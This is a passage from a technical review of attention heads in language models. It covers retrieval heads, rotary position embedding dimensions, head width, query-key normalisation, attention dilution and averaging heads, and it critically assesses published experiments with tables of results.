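Developers usually make a reasoning model by training an ordinary base model on worked solutions or with reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues found similar retrieval scores in related models, which suggests that such post-training leaves retrieval mostly to the same heads. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) report in *Thinking Sparks!* that post-training also brings other heads into use.

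One study traced circuits in models before and after post-training. Its method estimates how much each connection in the network contributes to the difference in the model's output between two versions of a prompt, and keeps the connections with the largest contributions. In this study, a head is called emergent if it belongs to the post-trained model's circuit but not to the base model's.

Qwen models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 kept about two thirds of the heads in the base model's circuit and added many new ones. Training a Qwen mathematics model on worked solutions had a similar effect. About half of the new heads appeared within the first 100 training steps, and most remained until the end. Under reinforcement learning, heads joined and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell, and only a few new ones remained.

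Some of these heads may have more to do with style than reasoning. For the post-trained model, Park and colleagues compared a version of the prompt that used one of that model's typical openings, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", with a version that used a typical opening from the base model. For the base model, they swapped the two. A head that helps the model continue in a conversational style could therefore count as emergent.

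They tested the heads' importance by masking five to ten at a time, with mixed results:

| Score after masking | AIME 2024, 1.5B | AMC, 1.5B | AIME 2024, 7B | AMC, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
| Emergent heads | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
| Heads only in the base model's circuit | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |
| Heads in a circuit for trivia questions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

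One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the smaller model lost a single problem without its emergent heads. The larger model solved four more problems without its emergent heads, but it also improved when Park and colleagues masked either of the other sets of heads, which suggests that much of the change is noise. On AMC, another mathematics competition, masking the emergent heads lowered the smaller model's score by seven points, but masking the heads from the base model's circuit lowered it by 13.

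The evidence is stronger for the model trained on worked solutions. Masking about ten of its emergent heads sharply lowered its scores on every benchmark, often to near zero. General damage to the model could still explain some of this drop, since masking the trivia heads also reduced the 1.5B model's scores to zero.

The two findings are compatible because Wu and colleagues measured copying from long inputs, while Park and colleagues measured heads' contributions on short mathematics prompts. Neither group tested whether the emergent heads copy or depend on distant tokens. A base model's list of retrieval heads is therefore probably still useful for recall in its reasoning version, but it could leave out heads that matter for reasoning.

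DuoAttention's poor results on reasoning models don't show whether those models need different heads. A reasoning model writes much longer answers, so its streaming heads lose more text and small errors have more time to accumulate. The same heads might have failed in the instruction-tuned model if it had written answers of the same length.

### Improving a model through its retrieval heads

Masking experiments show what a model loses without certain heads. Two interventions in early 2026 instead used retrieval heads to try to improve a model.

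In *From Interpretability to Performance* (January 2026), Ma and Okazaki generated two responses to each of about 294,000 ordinary chat prompts, one from the intact model and one with its retrieval heads masked. They then trained the model to prefer the intact version's responses, using direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. They call the method RetMask. As a control, they masked the same number of heads that were not retrieval heads. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HELMET, a set of long-context tasks, with inputs of 128,000 tokens:

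| | Before training | RetMask | Other heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95.13 | 95.44 | 96.69 |
| Answers from retrieved passages | 58.58 | 59.71 | 59.00 |
| Answers with citations | 3.09 | 5.25 | 3.45 |
| Ranking passages by relevance | 13.73 | 18.16 | 11.38 |
| Many-shot learning | 83.80 | 84.92 | 84.28 |
| Questions on long documents | 42.69 | 43.84 | 40.93 |
| Summarization | 27.81 | 33.45 | 34.62 |
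| Average | 46.40 | 48.68 | 47.19 |

The control produced about a third of the average gain, so some of the improvement comes from this kind of training in general. Summarization improved slightly more in the control, and recall had little room to improve. The benefit of targeting retrieval heads is clearest for citations and passage ranking, where the model has to find the right source among many. The training prompts averaged only 64 tokens, so the model didn't learn these tasks from long examples.

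The effect was weaker in other models. Qwen3-8B improved from 44.73 to 45.62 at 128,000 tokens, but masking heads completely at random gave 45.86. Ma and Okazaki suggest that RetMask works best when a few heads do most of the copying, because when more heads share it, the unmasked ones can compensate and the two responses differ less. The score distributions of their models fit this explanation, but they tested only four models.

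In Llama, copying scores rose by an average of 0.051 in the heads that had been masked and by 0.001 in the others. But training could change all the model's weights, so other changes may have caused some of the gains. Masking the retrieval heads again after training and comparing the resulting loss with that in the original model would help show how much of the gains came from these heads.

*DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a model's attention during generation without changing its weights. The work started from a task in which the model follows a path through a long list of links, each leading to exactly one next step. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B's single-step accuracy fell from over 90% to about 20%. Even at that length, the correct link usually ranked in the top 5% by QRHead attention, but it received much less attention than in shorter lists.

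DySCO therefore increases attention to the tokens that these heads select. Before writing each token, it

1. runs the model up to its middle layers and averages the attention of the QRHeads, with some weight on the previous step's average;
2. selects the smallest set of tokens that holds at least 95% or 97.5% of this attention, up to a limit of 8,192 tokens;
3. runs the whole model with log β added to the selected tokens' scores in every head.

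The last step multiplies each selected token's weight by β before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. If the selected tokens hold 10% of a head's attention and β is 2, their share rises to 0.2/1.1, or 18%.

With inputs of 128,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B gained 6.7 points (18%) on LongBench v2, which tests reasoning over realistic documents, and 3.5 points on CLIPPER. It also gained 3.5 points (22%) on MRCR, where the model has to find one conversation among many similar ones, but Ye and colleagues had used MRCR to choose DySCO's settings. To test what the QRHeads contribute, they replaced them with random heads, and in another test they kept the initial selection of tokens throughout the answer:

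| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary decoding | DySCO | Random heads | Fixed selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2, 64,000 tokens | 43.4 | 51.2 | 47.0 | 47.5 |
| Following a path, 16,000 tokens | 19 | 33 | 20 | 23 |
| Multiple-choice questions on long texts, 128,000 tokens | 61 | 66 | 63 | 64 |

On the path task, nearly all of DySCO's gain depends on using QRHeads and updating the selection at each step. On LongBench v2, random heads produced almost half of the gain, so part of it comes from strengthening attention to whatever tokens a random sample of heads already attends to. DySCO's gains are evidence that QRHeads select useful tokens, but they don't identify which heads use those tokens to reach an answer, because DySCO changes attention in every head.

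DySCO hardly changed some results. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on the multiple-choice questions rose only from 61 to 62. On MRCR without written reasoning, the same model scored 18.6 with DySCO and 18.9 when Ye and colleagues sharpened all attention equally. On the path task with 4,000-token lists, Qwen3-32B already did well, and its score went from 80 to 79. At 32,000 tokens its score rose from 21 to 33, but Qwen3-8B's rose only from 1 to 2.

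## How a head reaches distant tokens

To retrieve a fact from 50,000 tokens back, a head has to score the matching token well above the thousands of tokens in between. In most recent open models, rotary position embedding (RoPE) changes these scores according to distance, and it affects some of a head's dimensions far more than others.

### Pairs of dimensions that turn at different speeds

RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. Before the head computes a score, RoPE rotates every arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. The angle between a query's arrow and a key's arrow therefore changes only with the distance between the two tokens, so positions 1,000 and 990 give the same angle as positions 50,010 and 50,000.

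Each pair turns at its own speed. Pair i, counting from 0, turns by θ^(−2i/d) radians per token, where d is the number of dimensions in the head and θ is a base that the developers choose. Its wavelength, the number of tokens it takes to make a full turn, is

$$\lambda_i = 2\pi\,\theta^{2i/d}$$

In a head with 128 dimensions, the fastest pair makes a full turn in about six tokens. The slowest, pair 63, takes 2π × 10,000^(126/128), or about 54,000 tokens, when the base θ is 10,000. *Resonance RoPE* (2024) gives this range for Llama and Llama 2. Llama 3 uses a base of 500,000, which raises the longest wavelength to about 2.6 million tokens.

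A pair's contribution to the score is the product of the two arrows' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose the arrows point the same way before rotation because the query and key match in content. The cosine at different distances is then:

| Distance in tokens | Fastest pair | Slowest pair, θ = 10,000 | Slowest pair, θ = 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | −0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
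| 10,000 | −0.95 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 10,003 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 27,000 | 0.41 | −1.00 | 1.00 |

The fastest-rotating pair is useless for finding a match at an unknown distance, because moving the needle by three tokens can change the pair's contribution to the attention score from strongly positive to strongly negative. The slowest pair's contribution stays nearly the same over thousands of tokens. With a base of 10,000, however, this pair has made half a turn by 27,000 tokens, and a match in content then lowers the score. This is one reason developers raise the base when they extend a model's context.

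### Fast pairs for position, slow pairs for content

The sensitivity of the fast pairs helps a head attend to a token at a fixed distance. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, describe how a previous-token head can work. Every key has the same arrow in a fast pair, and every query has that arrow turned back by one token's rotation. The two line up exactly when the key is one token back, whatever the words are. They found heads in Google's Gemma 7B that closely follow this pattern, and proved that a head can't do the same without a position encoding.

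Barbero and colleagues also measured the average length of the vectors in Gemma 7B, which limits how much each pair can contribute. The slow pairs had the longest vectors in every layer, while those of the fast pairs were noticeable mainly in the first and last layers. The researchers suspect that the slow pairs carry meaning, but they also proved that no slow pair can do this reliably over an unlimited context, because even the slowest eventually turns too far.

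To avoid this problem, they trained two-billion-parameter models in which the slowest pairs didn't rotate at all, and performance improved. The slow pairs therefore seem to be useful for the content they hold rather than for information about position.

RoPE weakens attention steadily with distance only in special cases, such as when the entries of the queries and keys are all equal, though it is often said to do so in general. Barbero and colleagues proved that for any query and any distance, some key gets its highest score at exactly that distance. A head's range under RoPE therefore depends on its learned weights, whereas ALiBi's distance penalty limits the range in advance.

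### Zeroing the slow pairs

Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, tested whether models depend on the slow pairs for retrieval. They first used a small artificial task in which an attention head had to look up values at varying positions. With RoPE, the head learned small weights for its fastest dimensions, and removing those dimensions hardly mattered. This pattern did not appear without RoPE. The two versions differed only in the position encoding, so RoPE caused the difference.

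They then gave three language models questions with 20 documents each, only one of which contained the answer. They selected heads that put much of their attention on the documents while the model processed the question and answer, and zeroed some of the 128 dimensions in those heads:

| Accuracy (%) | Nothing zeroed | Fastest 32 | Slowest 16 | Slowest 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 54.1 | 53.4 | 27.7 | 15.2 |
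| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 56.7 | 56.9 | 46.2 | 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 58.7 | 56.5 | 19.9 | 0.6 |

In Llama, the damage depended on distance. Zeroing the slowest 16 dimensions reduced accuracy from 60.5% to 13.8% when the answer was in the first document, but did not reduce it when the answer was in the last one, next to the question. The pattern was weaker in OLMo. Over short distances, dimension pairs that rotate at medium speed have not turned far, so they can probably match content too. Qwen did equally badly wherever the answer was, so this explanation may not cover every model.

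Chiang and Yogatama did not check whether zeroing random dimensions, or the same dimensions in other heads, would do similar harm. Bayram added both controls in June 2026. The main experiment used the 30 highest-scoring retrieval heads in OLMo-2-7B and 200 needle tests of 4,096 tokens, with the passphrase in the middle:

| Dimensions zeroed in each head | Recall, slowest dimensions | Recall, random dimensions |
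|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 48 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |

Zeroing the 32 slowest dimensions reduced recall from 1.00 to 0.18, while zeroing 32 random dimensions reduced it only to 0.98. A random set of 32 would include eight of the slowest 32 on average, so the control also removes some of these dimensions, with almost no loss of recall.

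Bayram zeroed the slowest dimensions in other heads from the same layers as a control, and recall stayed at 1.00. But he zeroed only 16 dimensions, and recall was still 0.89 when that many were zeroed in the retrieval heads. The control would be more convincing with 32 dimensions.

The experiment is good evidence that recall in OLMo-2 causally depends on the slow dimensions of these heads. Those dimensions probably helped to match the passphrase's content. They seem unlikely to have encoded long-range position here, although Bayram describes them that way. With OLMo-2's base of 500,000, the slowest 32 dimensions have wavelengths of at least 118,000 tokens. The passphrase was about 2,000 tokens from the question, so no pair of these dimensions had rotated by more than about six degrees, which would give little indication of where the passphrase was.

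The size of a dimension's weights is a poor predictor of its importance for recall. Zeroing the 16 dimensions with the largest query weights had no effect in OLMo-2. This result also weakens the inference that dimensions with long arrows are important in Gemma 7B, which is based only on observation.

### How far the result extends

Bayram repeated the test on four other models, zeroing the slowest eighth of the dimensions in about half of each model's detected heads. Recall fell by 0.14 in Mistral-7B, 0.20 in Gemma-2-9B, 0.59 in Qwen2.5-14B and 0.72 in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.13 in OLMo-2.

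We can infer little about the models from these differences, because the result depends heavily on how many heads are damaged. In Qwen2.5-14B, recall fell by only 0.05 when 30% of the detected heads were damaged, but by 0.98 when all of them were. The undamaged heads can evidently supply the answer until few are left.

The results also depend on how the heads are chosen. In one run on Mistral, damaging unlisted heads in the same layers eliminated recall, so that run isn't evidence that the effect is specific to the listed heads. This problem disappeared when Bayram chose Mistral's heads with the stricter copying score.

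Zeroing 16 of the slow dimensions raised perplexity on ordinary text by only 0.9% in OLMo-2 but by about 10% in Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen therefore relies on these dimensions for general language modelling too, though much less than for recall.

Bayram acknowledges that all these tests use artificial needles, that most cover only 4,096 tokens, and that many come from a single run. In the one test at 8,192 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B's recall fell to 0.22, compared with 0.28 for the same heads at 4,096. Bayram suggests that the dependence grows with distance, but three runs at the shorter length ranged from 0.28 to 0.34, so the gap is no larger than the variation between runs.

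### When retrieval heads appear in training

Bayram expected that a larger base might prevent retrieval heads from forming, but found no sign of it. Of the four models Bayram compared, Llama-2 had the smallest base and the fewest retrieval heads. This is only a correlation, and the models also differ in training data and architecture. Those differences evidently matter, since OLMo-2 had almost twice as many retrieval heads as Llama-3.1, although both have a base of 500,000.

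Across training checkpoints of a single OLMo-2 model, the number of retrieval heads rises sharply after two trillion tokens. Bayram concludes from this that retrieval heads are absent at first and emerge abruptly late in training.

The data don't support the first part of that conclusion. The record begins at 84 billion tokens, and the earliest checkpoints already had slightly more retrieval heads than the finished model, so the heads must have appeared before then. The later jump is also unstable. At step 700,000 the count dropped to 112 and then recovered. Bayram treats this as a passing dip, but it could equally mean that many heads sit close to the threshold and small changes in the model move them across it.

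Retrieval heads can form early in training. The small models that Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi trained for *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (October 2026) already had some retrieval heads after 100 billion tokens.

### Fewer, wider heads

Tokui and colleagues also tested how wide heads should be. They trained models from scratch with many narrow heads or a few wide ones, keeping the number of parameters and the size of the cache fixed. Three quarters of the layers had a sliding window of 512 tokens, and only the heads in the remaining layers varied in width. After training on long inputs, the models averaged the following on RULER at lengths from 4,000 to 256,000 tokens:

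| Dimensions per head | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, 0.6 billion parameters | 31.3 | 35.5 | 41.2 |
| RULER, 3 billion parameters | 35.9 | 36.7 | 50.9 |
| Retrieval heads, 0.6 billion parameters | 7.0 of 96 | 8.3 of 48 | 6.3 of 24 |

Pretraining loss hardly differed, so the usual measure of training progress would not have shown the advantage. Since the models otherwise had the same design and training, the improvement is reasonable evidence that width itself helps. But the smaller models' scores varied by several points across three runs, and each larger model had only one run.

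The share of retrieval heads rose from 7% to 26% in the smaller models, but only because the total number of heads fell while the number of retrieval heads stayed about the same. Each retrieval head was wider, so together they occupied about 3.6 times as many dimensions. This may explain the better scores, but Tokui and colleagues did not test it by masking those heads.

The benefit came mainly from wider queries and keys. Among the 0.6-billion-parameter models, one with 512-dimensional queries and keys and 128-dimensional values scored 37.8. The reverse arrangement scored 31.3, no better than using narrow queries, keys and values. Width therefore seems to help a head find the right token more than it helps the head pass on that token's information.

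Rotary position encoding (RoPE) may explain this. In the heads that could attend to the whole input, RoPE rotated only 64 dimensions with a base of 100, so even the slowest pair made a full turn in about 540 tokens. Reliable matching over longer distances would have to use the dimensions that didn't rotate. A 128-dimensional head has 64 of these, and a 512-dimensional head has 448. Varying the number of unrotated dimensions at a fixed head width would test this.

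Tokui and colleagues also froze the matrices that produce queries, keys, values and head outputs during the long-context training. Wide-headed models still gained 7.4 points from that training, while narrow-headed models gained nothing. Training those matrices as well added about two points at every width. Most of the advantage therefore came from changes elsewhere in the model, which alter what the heads receive and how later layers use their output.

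### Normalisation, sinks and entropy

In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) compared a wider range of design choices. They trained OlmPool, a set of 26 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on the same 140 billion tokens, then on 10 billion tokens of long documents. The models' scores on HELMET at 32,000 tokens ranged from 29.9 to 56.4, although they had performed similarly on short inputs.

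Query-key normalisation had the largest effect of any single choice. It rescales queries and keys to a standard size before the head computes scores, which makes training more stable. Some of the models also apply the layer's ordinary normalisation after the attention step instead of before it. Two sets of models show the effects separately:

| HELMET score | No query-key normalisation | With it | With it, and layer normalisation moved |
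|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 design, 32,000 tokens | 52.4 | 51.4 | 48.5 |
| Llama 3 design, 64,000 tokens | 48.4 | 42.4 | 39.6 |
| Olmo 3 design, 32,000 tokens | 53.7 | 46.3 | 47.5 |
| Olmo 3 design, 64,000 tokens | 47.8 | 39.1 | 41.1 |

These are controlled comparisons, so they can show that normalisation itself lowers the scores. The smaller differences are uncertain, because elsewhere in OlmPool two models that differed only in their random starting weights scored 42.9 and 47.4. The drops of 6 to 9 points are more convincing, especially since the models in each row shared starting weights wherever possible.

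Sliding-window layers also did more harm when combined with shared KV heads, another way of saving memory. They lowered scores by about one point when every query head had its own KV head, but by nine points on average when query heads shared KV heads.

In OlmPool, the models with query-key normalisation had lower entropy, meaning that their attention was more concentrated, whereas earlier research had found the opposite. The OlmPool result is surprising because normalisation limits scores, which could hurt a model by preventing its heads from concentrating their attention. If normalisation gives a 128-dimensional query and key an average squared entry of 1, their score can't exceed √128, or 11.3, unless learned multipliers raise it. That is just under the lead of 11.5 needed in the earlier example with 100,000 tokens.

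The models with normalisation also put less attention on the first 100 tokens, which Bertsch and colleagues count as the sink. Across the 26 models, stronger sinks and higher entropy were both correlated with better long-context scores, and sink strength accounted for 38% of the variation. This doesn't show that sinks improve recall, because normalisation could lower the scores and weaken the sinks independently.

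Average entropy is also an unreliable guide to performance. In the head-width experiment, long-context training lowered average entropy, and the models with the narrowest heads had the highest entropy and the worst scores. But the models with 256 and 512 dimensions per head had similar entropy and clearly different scores. An average over all heads can't show whether attention in the retrieval heads has become more or less concentrated.

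Bertsch and colleagues looked for retrieval heads directly, but the result was inconclusive. At the end of the prompt, models with query-key normalisation put less attention on the needle, though this was at best weakly related to their long-context scores. While the models wrote their answers, retrieval scores were very low in all 26 and differed little between designs. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that the models may be too weak to have identifiable retrieval heads, or may retrieve in some other way. The much smaller models with varying head widths did have retrieval heads after less training, so weakness is not a fully satisfying explanation. The scoring method may matter more, since Bertsch and colleagues measured how much attention fell on the needle, while Tokui and colleagues used Wu and colleagues' copying test.

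## Heads that spread their attention over many tokens

Tests for retrieval heads are designed to detect heads that focus on particular tokens. A head that spreads its attention over hundreds or thousands of tokens outputs an average of their value vectors, which can give the rest of the model information about the text's topic, language or style.

### Entropy and the effective number of tokens

The entropy of a head's attention at a given token is

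$$H = -\sum_j a_j \ln a_j$$

where the a_j are the attention weights. Entropy is easier to interpret as exp(H), the effective number of tokens. A head that divides its weight equally among 50 tokens has an effective number of 50.

A head that attends equally to 10,000 tokens has an entropy H of ln 10,000, or 9.21, and an effective number of 10,000. If it instead puts 0.9 of its weight on one token and spreads the rest evenly over the other 9,999, that token adds 0.09 to the entropy and the others add 1.15, so the effective number is about 3.5. For the heads that Xu and colleagues call rigid, the effective number is at most 1.00001.

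A low effective number doesn't show that a head has found anything useful, because, as *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* warns, low entropy does not establish whether the attended positions are relevant. For example, the token with 0.9 of the weight might be an attention sink with a value vector close to zero. The head's output would then be about a tenth of the average of the other 9,999 values, making it an averaging head with a weak output despite its effective number of 3.5. Leaving out the sink and rescaling the other weights would raise the effective number to 9,999.

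### Longer texts dilute attention

Concentration also depends on the length of the text. Suppose one token, the needle, scores 10 points above all the others, which have equal scores:

| Other tokens | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle's weight | 96% | 69% | 18% |
| Effective number of tokens | 1.6 | 33 | 20,000 |

A head's attention looks concentrated in a short text and diffuse in a long one, even when the match between query and key is the same. The head would still pass Wu and colleagues' copying test at 100,000 tokens, so a retrieval head can have high attention entropy.

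*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that a softmax head's entropy must approach its maximum as the text grows if its scores stay within fixed limits. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most Δ, no token can get more than e^Δ/n of the weight in a text of n tokens, so the effective number is at least n/e^Δ. With a range of 10, this guarantees an effective number of only 45 in a text of a million tokens. A head with a single high-scoring token becomes diffuse much sooner, as the table shows. *DashAttention* (2026) notes that restricting a head to its k highest-scoring tokens limits its entropy to ln k, and therefore its effective number to k.

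Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured dilution in a model that reads a collection of documents and writes the code of the one that answers a query. They trained this model, BlockSearch, from Qwen3-0.6B on collections of 256 documents and tested it on up to 10,000, about a million tokens. The results below are for layer 19, where the model settles on the first digit of its answer:

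| Documents | 500 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the right document's contribution, relative to the layer's attention output | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Queries where at least one of 16 heads scores the right document highest | 98% | 51% | 33% | 8% |
| Correct answers | 95.8% | 43.8% | 18.8% | 0.2% |

The layer's total attention output shrank by only 36%. With 10,000 documents, the layer still added a fairly large vector to the model's computation, but nearly all of it came from irrelevant documents. Some heads still gave the right document their highest score, though the later layers had no obvious mechanism for picking out the output of those heads.

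The collapse was due partly to dilution and partly to the larger collections containing more documents that closely resembled the right one. A conventional search model that scores each document separately, and so has no attention to dilute, also fell, from 95.5% to 20.2%. In BlockSearch, the right document's score fell as the collection grew. Documents in this design can't attend to one another, so the right document's keys don't depend on the rest of the collection. The query must have matched those keys less well, perhaps because earlier layers had mixed irrelevant material into it.

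An intervention gives better evidence that dilution matters. Gollapudi and colleagues used the attention scores in layer 16 to choose 256 documents and hid the rest from the later layers. With 10,000 documents, this raised accuracy from 0.2% to 18.8%, close to the search model's 20.2%. Multiplying attention scores by the logarithm of the number of documents, without hiding any, reached about 17%. In the needle example, this kind of scaling would increase the needle's lead from 10 at 1,000 tokens to 16.7 at 100,000. At 100,000 tokens, the needle's weight would then be 99% instead of 18%.

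Dilution should affect weak matches first. Oskin hid a fact among three similar ones and asked about it using either a distinctive word from the passage or a description that shared no content words with the passage. Models correctly answered at least nine in ten of the description questions when the fact was about 1,000 tokens back, but almost none at 32,000 or 128,000 tokens. When the question contained the exact word, Mistral-7B still answered about nine in ten at 32,000 tokens, as did Llama-3.1-70B at 128,000. A model asked about "the pet" may therefore fail to find a distant passage about "the cat".

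Differences in how far the right token's score leads the others could produce this pattern. If a description gave the right token a lead of 7 and an exact word gave it a lead of 12, the token's attention weight would fall from 52% among 1,000 tokens to 1% among 100,000 with the description, but only from 99% to 62% with the exact word. These leads are hypothetical, and Oskin's experiment doesn't separate dilution from other effects of distance.

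### What an average can carry

Averaging preserves what many tokens have in common. Suppose one dimension of a head's value vectors is 1 for British spellings such as "colour", −1 for American ones such as "color", and 0 for everything else. If 2% of the tokens are British spellings and none are American, a head that attends to all tokens equally outputs 0.02 in that dimension. Later layers can use the sign of this output to identify the variety of English, even though no single token is conclusive. Other dimensions could represent the text's language, topic or tone in the same way.

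Averaging over many tokens loses word order, except for what earlier layers encoded in the value vectors. It also nearly erases individual facts, since one digit of a passkey contributes only 0.01% of an average over 10,000 tokens.

Averaging over a text gives the frequency of a name but not the number of mentions, so ten mentions in 1,000 tokens produce the same output as 100 mentions in 10,000. A model could recover the count if another head averaged a marker found only on the first token. That head would output 1/n in a text of n tokens, and dividing the frequency by 1/n would give the number of mentions.

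When a model has to count, a head may also spread its attention over just the relevant tokens. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) looks for such "broad" retrieval heads in a small model with four layers of eight heads. Its score multiplies the head's total attention on the N items to count by exp(H)/N, where H is the entropy of the attention among those items alone. A head that puts 60% of its attention on ten such items scores 0.6 if it divides that attention equally among them and 0.06 if it puts it all on one. Ordinary entropy can't identify these heads because it treats relevant and irrelevant tokens alike.

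A head can also detect a topic from just a few words. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a direction in a two-layer model's attention output that is active throughout texts about pets. Words such as "dog" and "canine" account for most of the variation in its activity, and for over 90% when it is strongly active. This measure combines attention weights with values, so it doesn't show how concentrated the attention is. The head might attend mainly to the pet words, or it might attend evenly to all the words while only the pet words have values that point in this direction.

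### Positional kernels in GPT-2 Small

Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, worked out from the weights of GPT-2 Small how averaging heads can detect properties of a text. GPT-2 Small is a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. It adds a position vector to each token's vector, so in the first layer, before any attention has taken place, a key depends only on the token and its position.

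Gibson approximated each key as the sum of a position part and a content part. Because the exponential of a sum is a product, the attention weight on token i becomes

$$a_i = \frac{p_i\, c_i}{\sum_j p_j\, c_j}$$

Here p_i is the positional kernel, the weight that position i would get if all the tokens were identical. The factor c_i raises or lowers this weight depending on the token there. Normalisation mixes position and content, so the split isn't exact, but in the six heads that Gibson studied, this mixing typically moved only about 5% of the attention to different tokens.

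The kernels in the first layer come in three types. Local kernels give the most weight to the nearest tokens, slowly decaying kernels cover a broad stretch of recent text, and uniform kernels weight all tokens about equally.

The denominator makes a head hard to analyse because changing any one token changes the weights on all the others. But the denominator is an average of the content factors, weighted by the kernel. If tokens are independent draws from the same distribution, its variance is proportional to the sum of the squared kernel weights, which is small when the kernel is broad. For example, if the content factors have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the denominator's standard deviation is 0.5/√500, or about 2% of its mean, when the kernel covers 500 tokens equally, and about 22% when it covers only five. The denominator of a broad head that depends only weakly on content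 is therefore nearly constant from text to text.

Gibson used this to link six slowly decaying heads to neurons, the individual units in the part of the layer that follows attention:

1. Take one ordinary text for calibration, set the current token to "the" halfway through the context, and record the six heads' denominators.
2. Treat those denominators as constants and replace the six similar kernels with one median kernel. Apart from the kernel weight for its position, each earlier token now adds a fixed amount to a neuron's input, whatever the other tokens are.
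3. Calculate that amount for every token in the vocabulary, and keep the neurons that at least 20 tokens affect strongly.

Most of the selected neurons respond to recognisable properties. Neuron 704, for example, distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The tokens with the highest contributions include "London", "favour" and "Labour", and those with the lowest include "Texas", "favor" and "color". The neuron was not active on the calibration text, so searching that text for what activated it would have missed this property.

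Gibson then compared the approximation with what the six heads contributed to each selected neuron on 1,000 random web texts. The median correlation was 0.95, and the median share of variation left unexplained was 14%. A correlation of 0.95 would leave 10% unexplained after the best rescaling, so some of the error is probably a consistent bias. The high correlation supports the account of what the heads add to the neurons' inputs, but it doesn't show how much the model's predictions depend on those neurons.

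The method assumes that the calibration text resembles the text under study. Some heads attend more to stop words, common words such as "the" and "of", so their denominators change when these words are unusually frequent or rare. Computer code changes the denominators of two heads substantially. The approximation consistently underestimates the heads' contribution to a neuron that responds to religious text when the input is the Bible, which also has an unusual density of stop words. Calibrating on similar text should help, but that requires knowing what kind of text to expect.

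Real words also cluster by subject rather than occurring independently, so a denominator can vary more than calculated. In later layers, a token's key also depends on the text around it, so the separation into position and content no longer applies directly.

With rotary encoding, the same head could also prefer one word to another at some distances and reverse that preference at others, so a single content factor for each word may not exist. Gibson therefore limited the analysis to models that encode position in simpler ways. A rotary head that relied only on its slowest pairs of dimensions might come close to meeting the assumptions, because those pairs barely rotate across thousands of tokens, but this would need testing.

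### Averaging a window or the whole text

A diffuse head can still be local, as some of GPT-2's heads show. According to *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2*, the attention of six first-layer heads decays exponentially over about 50 tokens. If the weight falls by a factor of e every 50 tokens, the effective number of tokens is about 136, yet 99.4% of the weight lies within the last 256 tokens. A head that attended uniformly to a text of 100,000 tokens would also be diffuse, but only 0.3% of its weight would fall on the last 256.

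Heads that concentrate their attention may even be more local than heads that spread it. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) found three heads in Qwen3-0.6B whose entropy stayed below 0.06 across 11 tasks, and four whose entropy stayed above 0.5. The tokens that the low-entropy heads attended to most were nearly all close by, while the high-entropy heads attended to relevant tokens further away. The other 441 heads met neither condition, so these seven are weak evidence about heads in general.

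"High entropy" also means little without a scale. The paper's threshold of 0.5 corresponds to an effective number of only 1.6 tokens if its values are ordinary entropies, but 32 tokens in a 1,000-token text if they are fractions of the maximum entropy.

### Why the usual tests miss averaging heads

A head that spreads its attention almost evenly over distant text will almost always fail Wu and colleagues' copying test, because any of thousands of tokens could have the highest weight. RazorAttention's test also misses such heads, because they give earlier copies of a token no more weight than other tokens.

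DuoAttention can detect heads that don't copy, but it trains on repeating passkeys made of random words. The average of the surrounding story doesn't help predict those words, so losing it may hardly change the model's hidden state, and training would then label the head that computes it a streaming head. PruLong trains on natural documents, so it is more likely to find such a head if the distant average improves the model's predictions.

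Labelling these heads as streaming would often do no harm, because the recent window is a sample of the text and, in a uniform document, gives a reasonable estimate of the full average. If 2% of the tokens have some property, a random sample of 256 contains about five of them, and the estimate is typically off by about 0.9 percentage points. That is accurate enough to recognise a language or a broad subject.

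The estimate is poor for rarer properties. If one token in 1,000 carries the relevant information, a sample of 256 has a 77% chance of containing none. The window also fails when recent text differs from the rest, for example when a short English question follows a long French contract. The head would then average only the question. RazorAttention's compensation token stores the average of the deleted tokens, so it might preserve much of the information such a head uses.

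A test for averaging heads would have to depend on a property that is spread throughout the document and that the final text doesn't reveal. For instance, a model could read a long text in either British or American spelling, then a neutral passage, and have to continue in the original spelling. If restricting a head made the model choose the wrong spelling, the head would depend on distant tokens even though it never retrieved any one of them.

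### Heads with several jobs

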